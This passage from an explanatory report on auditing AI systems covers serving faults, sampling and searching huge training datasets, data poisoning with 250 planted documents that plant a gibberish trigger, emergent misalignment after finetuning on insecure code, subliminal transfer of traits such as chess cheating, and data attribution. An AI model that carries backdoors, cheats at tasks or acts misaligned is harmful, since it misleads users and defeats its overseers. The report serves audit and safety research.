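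Instructions are easier to read than weights, but their effect still depends on the model. "Reflect the tone of the post" sounds harmless, and another model might have followed it but still refused to praise Hitler.

### Faults in serving software

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse, and some suspected the company of lowering quality on purpose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models for users. The table combines figures from the postmortem and InfoQ (2025).

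| Fault | Models affected | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 per cent of requests from 5 August, 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August for the Opus models, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

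The first fault grew worse on 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic among its servers. Many users had no trouble, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

An auditor could have found the first two faults by checking the routing and the server settings, which might not be in the source code. The third was in the compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a particular chip. Even if every line of Anthropic's code was correct, the chips could have done something else. Bad answers look the same whether they are caused deliberately or by accident, so to test the suspicion that the company had deliberately made its models worse, an auditor would have to look at the records of what it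 deployed and when.

Training and testing a model on different types of chip can also make a result look better than it is. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tried to make their models more consistent by training them on rewritten versions of the same grids. For one design, this appeared to cut the error on rewritten grids by 87 per cent. Most of that gain appeared because they had trained the comparison model with a mathematical routine on one type of chip and tested it with the equivalent routine on another. Switching the routine without changing the weights raised the comparison model's average error on ordinary grids from 0.0125 to 0.0885.

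## Searching training data at the scale of trillions of words

To know what a model learned from, an auditor needs its training data as well as its code. Even with full access, an auditor could read only a tiny part of a frontier model's training data.

### How long the reading would take

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In the web text measured in *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026), samples averaged 501 words and 770 tokens, or 0.65 words per token. At that ratio, DeepSeek's training text is about 21.5 trillion words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 1.4 billion hours, or about 715,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

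The estimate is rough, partly because developers split text into tokens in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens in its training run and estimates that other models' methods would have counted more than 15 trillion. The number of words per token also varies with the kind of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained its models in stages of more than 30 trillion, about 5 trillion and hundreds of billions of tokens, or roughly 36 trillion in all. At 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb, reading that much text would take 900,000 working years.

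One auditor reading full time for a year would get through 30 million words, or about one word in every 700,000 of DeepSeek's.

### What a random sample can find

Auditors can read a random sample of a dataset. If a fraction p of the items have some problem, one random item is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

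| Frequency of the problem | Chance of finding it in 4,000 items | Items needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100 per cent | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 per cent | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.4 per cent | 3 million |

An auditor can estimate how often a common problem occurs from a random sample of 4,000 items as accurately in a dataset of a trillion items as in one of a million, because the formula for sampling error doesn't include the size of the dataset. If none of the 4,000 items has the problem, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 4,000 items in the whole dataset have it.

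A large dataset can contain many bad items even if a random sample of it contains none. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.16 billion documents in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in Ai2's open family. If a random sample of 4,000 of those documents contained no bad ones, the full dataset could still contain more than 2 million. Random sampling is therefore good evidence for a claim such as "less than 1 per cent of the text is abusive", but poor evidence for "we used no pirated books".

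If the data comes in labelled collections, an auditor can do better by sampling from each one. Suppose a developer has 500 collections, and one small one consists entirely of pirated books. A random sample of the whole dataset might easily miss it, but taking one item from each collection would turn up one of the books. This works only if the list of collections is complete, which it wasn't in the Apertus team's discarded training run.

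### China's sampling standard

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It combines sampling the training data with testing the model's answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard requires developers to sample each source of data, such as a website or a purchased collection, before and after collecting from it. They must not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers 29 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. An appendix of reference methods describes further checks.

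| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10 per cent of each type | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Personal information in training data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for every item containing it |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90 per cent acceptable |
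| Model's answers, by machine | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The check by hand measures proportions well. A dataset passes if no more than 160 of 4,000 sampled items are bad. If 5 per cent of the dataset were bad, the sample would contain about 200 bad items on average, and the dataset would pass only about one time in 500. A dataset with 3 per cent bad items would pass almost every time, though in one the size of OLMo 2's that would be 95 million documents.

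The check for personal information is stricter, because the data fails if it contains even one item without consent or another legal basis. But if one item in 10,000 has that fault, a sample of 4,000 will include no such items two times in three.

Questioning the model can reveal faults that the data samples missed, but the samples are still needed to check consent. Developers can run all these checks themselves, so a model can pass without an audit. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

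### Two hundred and fifty documents

A problem can be much too rare for such checks to find and still affect the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes an experiment by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing a fixed number of planted documents into each model's training text. With 250 planted documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the researchers saw no such effect.

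In this experiment, whether the attack worked depended on the number of planted documents, not their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger datasets harder to tamper with. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, and the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of them.

OLMo 2's training documents average about 1,460 tokens. At that length, 260 billion tokens would be about 178 million documents, and a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 180 chance of including any of the 250. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be about 23 billion documents, and the chance would fall to 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of finding at least one, auditors would have to read about 63 million documents, which would take one person 2,000 working years.

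Souly and colleagues didn't train on trillions of tokens, so the number needed at that scale could be different. They also tested simple behaviours, which are easy to measure.

A machine check of 10 per cent of the data, as in the Chinese standard, would probably cover about 25 of the 250 documents. But the software would have to flag them as bad, and even if it did, 25 documents among billions would make no visible difference to whether the data met a 98 per cent pass mark. To catch a rare problem, an auditor has to investigate individual flagged documents as well as calculate a rate.

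### Keyword and exact-match search

The simplest search program takes a list of words or patterns and returns every passage that contains one. This works well for text with a fixed form. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using rules to find email addresses and phone numbers in collected text and replace each one with a placeholder. The developers also check the rules for false positives, since a product code can look like a phone number.

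Word lists are less reliable for judging meaning. A search for "bomb" returns histories of the Second World War and reviews of bad films, and it misses instructions that use slang. The Chinese standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Scanning trillions of tokens for each query would be slow, so researchers build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the sorted entries begin "cat saw", "dog", "saw the", "the cat" and "the dog", so the two passages that start with "the" are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. This takes about 43 steps for the 5 trillion tokens the researchers indexed. The text and index together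 occupy 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index less than half the size of the original text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes of internet text in 50 days. The program counts how often a string of characters occurs and retrieves the documents that contain it. Counting takes under half a second for short strings and up to 25 seconds for strings of 1,000 characters.

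The researchers used the index to look for questions from 24 tests of AI models. If a model has seen a test's questions in training, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its pieces appeared in the indexed text. Twelve of the tests had a significant number of dirty questions. The worst affected was a reading test called SQuAD, where up to 40 per cent of the questions were dirty. Most of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer.

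An auditor who doesn't yet know what to search for can start with general statistics. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides 16 such analyses and applies them to ten public text collections. They found personal information, abusive language and questions from published tests that the collections' builders hadn't documented. About half the documents in RedPajama, one widely used collection, were duplicates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a collection of old Polish texts, observes that outsiders keep finding things in published collections that the builders didn't report. Its team checked the contents before training, so that the published collection would match the one the models learned from.

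Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace to match a model's answers to text in its training data. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, all within about 4.5 seconds. For instance, when OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", OLMoTrace found pages containing those words, and users could open them to judge whether the sources were reliable.

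A match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from the matching training document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause. The phrase may be common, or the model may have assembled it from other sources. Some methods estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but the team thinks they need too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

Exact matching fails when someone has reworded or translated the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that also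 occurred in many other programs.

Developers now routinely reword text when preparing training data. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from a university in Abu Dhabi, software generated about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main pre-training collection, partly by rewriting existing material. If a developer had a model rewrite a pirated book, a search for the book's sentences might find nothing, so an auditor would need to see what went into the rewriting program. The K2 team has published its programs for generating text, which few developers do.

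### Classifiers and language models as readers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a document or image is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Unlike a keyword list, it can detect abuse that contains no listed word. It is less reliable on material unlike its training examples, such as a new slang term or a language that was rare in them.

Small error rates also matter at this scale. Suppose one in 100,000 of DeepSeek's roughly 23 billion documents is bad, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of bad documents while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of good ones. The classifier would flag about 230,000 bad documents and 230 million good ones, so only about one in 1,000 flagged documents would be bad.

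The classifier's flags are still useful to an auditor. A random sample of 4,000 flagged documents would contain about four bad ones, while a random sample of the whole dataset would need 400,000 documents to contain that many. The auditor should also sample unflagged documents to see what the classifier misses.

Removing bad documents from training data is difficult at this scale. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that many filters with high detection rates discard too much harmless text when applied to trillions of tokens. Attackers can also write innocuous-looking text that gets past a filter. Banerjee and Aarne think it may be easier to start from a specific bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and look for the documents that could have caused it.

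A language model can read each document and answer a written question about it, such as "Does this text contain a person's medical details?" The auditor can change the question without training a new classifier, and can ask the model to quote the relevant passage. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading 33 trillion tokens would cost $3.3 million. A more capable model at $3 per million would cost $99 million, not counting the cost of generating answers.

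A language model needs roughly a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it. A model a tenth the size of the one being audited could therefore read all the pre-training data using about 3 per cent of the computation used for pre-training. A large developer could supply that much computation, and an auditor could reduce the amount needed by using a lightweight classifier to choose which documents the model reads.

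Language models that screen training data also make mistakes, and asking the same model twice may produce the same mistake. A document can contain instructions that mislead the model reading it. A model that reads documents one at a time also can't detect that a million of them are near-copies, or that a group of people is missing from the collection. The auditor should have people check a random sample of the model's answers, including those for documents it labelled harmless.

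### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses led to images of child sexual abuse.

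Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel couldn't download a sample and look at it. LAION had already run a classifier that scored each image for unsafe content, and Thiel started with those that scored high. Software compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Thiel then searched for images similar to the matches. The investigation found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

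That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 images would have had about a 1 in 450 chance of including at least one. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprints match only images that child-protection organisations already know about, and many of the listed addresses no longer worked.

LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links using lists from child-protection organisations. This didn't change the models that developers had already trained on the original. Thiel could search the dataset without the cooperation of any company that had used it, because LAION had published its list of links.

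### Testing whether a model saw a given text

If a developer withholds its training data, an outsider may still be able to test the model for signs that it was trained on a particular text. A membership test uses the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens to score how likely it is that the text was in the training data. Some products hide those probabilities from users.

The basic test of whether a model was trained on a text uses the same error measure as training. Suppose a model gives the tokens of one news article a typical probability of 25 per cent, for an error of 1.39, and those of similar articles 10 per cent, for an error of 2.30. The lower error may mean that the model saw the first article in training. But the model may instead have seen other reports that quote the same press release, or the article may be full of stock phrases.

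In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran several tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data. They used models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they knew the right answers. Most of the tests did barely better than guessing. A large model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, among a great many others, which leaves little trace. Texts inside and outside the collection also overlap heavily, which makes them hard to tell apart. Some earlier tests had appeared to work because the texts outside the training data were newer, so the tests were partly detecting dates.

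A writer can get stronger evidence that a model was trained on an article by preparing before publication. The writer drafts 1,000 equally plausible versions of one sentence, picks one at random to print, and later checks the probability a model assigns to each version. If neither the article nor a copy of it was in the training data, the printed version would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first-place ranking is good evidence that one of them was.

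A lower ranking proves little, since the model could have learned from the article without memorising that sentence. Membership tests can therefore provide evidence that a developer used a text, but they can't confirm that the developer didn't use it.

### Reinforcement learning leaves no fixed library

All these methods rely on the training text existing before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of that text during training. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the team trained separate versions for five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes this kind of training in both real and artificial environments.

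An auditor can read the tasks before training, but not the model's attempts at them, which are produced during training. Suppose a developer sets 50,000 tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, averaging 20,000 tokens per attempt. One pass through the tasks then produces 16 billion tokens, which would take about 350 working years to read. The model also changes during training, so its attempts on the last day may use methods that never appeared on the first.

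DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models and then combined their skills using on-policy distillation. In this method, the model being trained writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists. This stage, too, trains the model on text that didn't exist when the stage began.

If nobody saved the attempts, an auditor could try to recreate them. The K2 team published 380 checkpoints and the programs that generate its later training data. The auditor could load a checkpoint and set it the same tasks, but the attempts would be similar, not identical, because models choose tokens partly at random. DeepSeek has written software that makes its calculations exactly repeatable, but an exact replay would also need the original random numbers and the original replies from every outside service, such as a search engine, which may return different results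 a week later.

It is much easier to save each attempt as it happens, along with its score and the checkpoint that produced it. An auditor can then choose which attempts to sample. Suppose a model learns to cheat on one type of programming task late in training, and cheating appears in one of every 10,000 attempts overall. A random sample of 1,000 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. If cheating appears in one of every 200 high-scoring attempts at that type of task in the final week, a random sample of 1,000 of those attempts has a 99 per cent chance of including one.

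## Why known training data does not predict behaviour

Even an auditor who could read and remember all of a model's training data couldn't tell from it how the model behaves, because developers can make very different systems from the same data. Cen and colleagues argue that an auditor can at best use the data to infer which models are likely to result from it.

A hypothetical file covers 200 men and 200 women who applied for a job. Managers hired 100 of the men and 50 of the women, and 60 per cent of the hires in each group later got good reviews. One developer trains a model on the file to predict whom the managers would hire, and it gives men an average score of 0.50 and women 0.25. Another developer trains a model on the same file to predict which hires will get good reviews, and it gives both groups an average score of 0.60.

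An auditor could tell these two models apart by reading the training code, which specifies what each one predicts. But two experiments from 2025 show that someone who reads both the data and the code for a language model can still be badly wrong about how it will behave.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The finetuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

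*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. In the original tests, neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that an insecure answer implies bad intentions only if nobody asked for it. An auditor who scanned the answers for security flaws would have found the same number in the harmful dataset and the one with changed requests.

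Other teams have reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for auditors to spot.

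In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) finetuned four open models on bad medical, legal or security advice. They asked each finetuned model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another AI model judged between 16.67 and 35 per cent of the answers to be misaligned. No model finetuned on good advice in the same subjects gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

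Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this view, the model learned about villains in pre-training, and the narrow finetuning data makes it act like one.

Vetter and colleagues found similar patterns in their four models. To trace the source, they searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most strongly, and found stories of villains and domination. Finetuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but finetuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. An auditor looking for sinister content would therefore have picked out the wrong documents.

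Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and argue that the effect is predictable. Before finetuning, they compared the model's internal activity on each test question with its average activity on the finetuning data. The finetuned model gave worse answers to questions that were closer to the data by this measure. The correlation between distance from the data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the layer of each model that predicted best. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before finetuning predicted its scores afterwards.

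These results qualify the claim that data can't predict behaviour, but they don't help an auditor who has only the data, because the prediction also requires white-box access to the model before finetuning. Li and colleagues showed that the effect of training data depends heavily on things other than its content. When they rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 per cent.

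Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* and at first found that a few dozen good examples reversed it. That quick recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the dataset in which users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, and found that it wasn't entirely harmless. When they worded their test questions like the training requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o, although both models had been trained on identical data.

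The proportion of bad data is a poor guide too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model seemed well behaved on the usual questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they told it to format them as Python code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 finetuning datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They regard the cause as an open question, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data.

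### Subliminal learning from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Unlike the insecure code, the training data in this case had no faults that a reader could see.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then finetuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways. When the researchers used Qwen's default system prompt in both finetuning and testing, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per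 cent of their answers, compared with 8.9 per cent without the finetuning. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love wolves slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the next digit, in a way that depends on its weights. A student that starts from the same weights can match those probabilities by changing in the same direction, so it also acquires the preference. In a model with different weights, the instruction would affect the digit probabilities differently. In the original experiments, a preference passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect.

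When a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from training data, most of the signal is in a few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier researchers compared teachers with different preferences and located the rare positions where they would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removed the effect. An auditor would have to run the teachers to find these positions, because they can't be identified by reading the numbers in the training data.

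More serious traits can pass from teacher to student in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher was a model that the researchers had steered to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers not steered towards cheating. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, as well as from the numbers it chose, so their training data held more information than the number sequences alone.

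*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model can pass a trait to a student model even through scores. The student trained only on its own answers, and a judge with a hidden trait scored them. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges with and without the trait.

Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile. They used LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers did so in only 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the system prompt it had seen in training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects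 Using Text Optimization*, found that changing the training method could bring out the effect in models that had seemed immune, so a failure to transfer in one set-up is weak evidence that the effect will be absent in another.

Hu and colleagues also showed that an auditor with both the numbers and the teacher's original model can often recover the secret. Their method searches for the instruction that would make the model most likely to produce the numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the right animal. Seven other methods for finding such instructions never produced one that named it.

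*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents another method, which estimates the effect of a dataset before anyone trains on it. In one test, the method predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23.2 per cent of the time, but after training it appeared 63.4 per cent of the time. Checks based on keywords and meaning did worse, predicting zero.

### Tracing an output back to its causes

Data attribution works backwards from something the model wrote to the training examples that caused it. In principle, an auditor could remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. OLMo 2's training data contains 3.16 billion documents, so testing each one this way would take 3.16 billion training runs.

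Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the output the auditor wants to explain, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L is how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The Hessian, H, is how much those gradients change as the weights move, averaged over the training data. Multiplying its inverse by the example's gradient estimates how the weights would shift without that example. Multiplying the result by the output's gradient estimates how that shift would change the model's error on the output. A positive score means the model would have been worse at producing the output without the example.

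A model with one weight can illustrate the arithmetic. It predicts delivery times from ten past deliveries, nine of which took 4 days and one 14. If the error is half the squared difference, the best single prediction is the average, 5 days. An auditor wants to know how the 14-day delivery affected the model's error on a new delivery that took 8 days. The gradients are 5 − 14 = −9 for the old delivery and 5 − 8 = −3 for the new one. Their product divided by H, the second derivative of the error, gives the influence. H is 1 here, so the influence is 27. Dividing by the ten examples gives a predicted rise in error of 2.7 if the old delivery were removed. Retraining without it lowers the prediction to 4 days and raises the error from 4.5 to 8, a rise of 3.5, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

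Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a large model, because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. For the larger Apertus model, that would be about five billion trillion numbers. Researchers use approximations instead, but even these require calculating a gradient for every training example they want to score. In 2023 *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied one such approximation to models with up to 52 billion weights. It still took so much computation that the team had to study models smaller than the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain, and they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to it.

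The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop training large models well before that.

Text-matching tools such as OLMoTrace look for training passages that share words with a model's output. An influence function can give a high score to a passage that shares no words with the output, if learning from it changed the relevant weights. That should make influence functions better at finding what caused an output, but recent tests have had mixed results.

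Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept the test cases that only the model with those sentences got right. A good method for tracing behaviour to training data should rank those sentences near the top. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent at best, while BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words, scored 100 per cent. Influence functions did better than BM25 on facts, but reached only 35 per cent. Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant, such as a sentence about Paris that didn't mention France.

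Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned each one from. When a single document stated each fact, one leading attribution method found about 90 per cent of the right documents. When 50 documents stated each fact in different words, it found less than 10 per cent. Text matching did well throughout, though the unusual invented names made matching easier. The researchers traced much of the failure to averaging scores over whole documents, when only a few tokens contained the fact. They raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points by counting only the highest-scoring tokens and changing the error measure so that it didn't ignore words the model already predicted confidently.

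*MAGIC* (2025), a method that needs more computation, follows the effect of each example through the actual training run, including its random choices. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the underlying calculation takes about as much computation as training the model, and the predictions have been almost perfect in tests. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checked the predictions by retraining and scored them on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the actual effects. The method scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on short stretches of training. Over a full run, where a frontier developer would need it to work, it scored only about 0.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

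Training data attribution methods give conflicting results, so someone with an interest in the answer could try several and report the most convenient one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes this risk. An auditor can reduce it by choosing the method before seeing any results and, if the budget allows, by retraining a small model without the suspected examples.

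### What training data does establish

Many claims are about the training data itself, and the data is the best evidence for testing them. One pirated book in the training files refutes a developer's claim to have used none, whether or not the model can quote it. Including patients' medical records may break privacy law even if the model never repeats a name. However, a search that finds no such material does not prove that the files contain none.

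If a search of the training data finds a test's questions, the model's score on that test is also in doubt, because the model may have memorised the answers. The auditor can't tell from the data how much memorisation raised the score, and has to write new questions to find out.

A gap in the training data gives an auditor a reason to test the model, but it does not show how the model behaves. If a speech system's training recordings include nobody over 70, the auditor knows that the developer neglected older speakers. But the system may have learned enough from younger speakers to understand older ones well.

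Training data can also suggest less obvious tests. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes unintended behaviours in both frontier and open models, many of which the researchers traced to specific features of the post-training data. For example, the data might include many corrections of false statements that all follow one sentence pattern. An auditor who noticed this could test whether the model also "corrects" true statements written in that pattern. Training data has also helped auditors find a flaw that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

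An auditor can draw a stronger conclusion when a whole topic is missing from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data would keep a model from acquiring knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed the 8.42 per cent of pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A less strict version used a classifier in the last stage of training to put back harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

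The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by finetuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

The result depends on removing the subject broadly. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered more narrowly, removing the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, such as a city and its country, and many that mentioned only one half. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Their filter probably missed some names, and a model can often guess a fact from related ones. Guessing a laboratory procedure is harder when nearly everything written about the field is missing.

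Filtering also can't control what information a model receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. An auditor who has checked only the training data can therefore support a developer's claim that a model didn't learn a subject, but can't rule out that a product with web search could help with it.

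## What behavioural tests measure

An auditor has to run a product to find out what it does, whatever its training data contained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a later version of Cen and Alur's paper, concludes that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose a bank says its customer-service chatbot never reveals one customer's details to another. An auditor first makes the claim precise, for example by deciding whether half an address counts as a detail. The auditor then chooses inputs, runs the chatbot on them, judges each answer, and infers how the chatbot would behave in conversations outside the test.

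The auditor has to test the product customers use, with its prompt, filters and settings, and should ask each question several times because the answers can vary. When a fault is rare, errors in judging the answers can outnumber the real cases, just as a classifier's false alarms can outnumber the bad documents it finds in training data.

The inputs an auditor should test depend on the claim. "Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 reveals private details" is a claim about an average, so the auditor needs a random sample of ordinary conversations. "The chatbot never reveals private details" is a claim about the worst case, so the auditor should look for the question most likely to make the chatbot reveal them. A critic who says that a customer could trick the chatbot only has to show that this is possible.

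Cen and Alur write a requirement as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g measures how far it exceeds a limit. If the limit is on the difference in approval rates between two groups, g is the actual difference minus the permitted one. For a worst-case requirement, the formula is

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η

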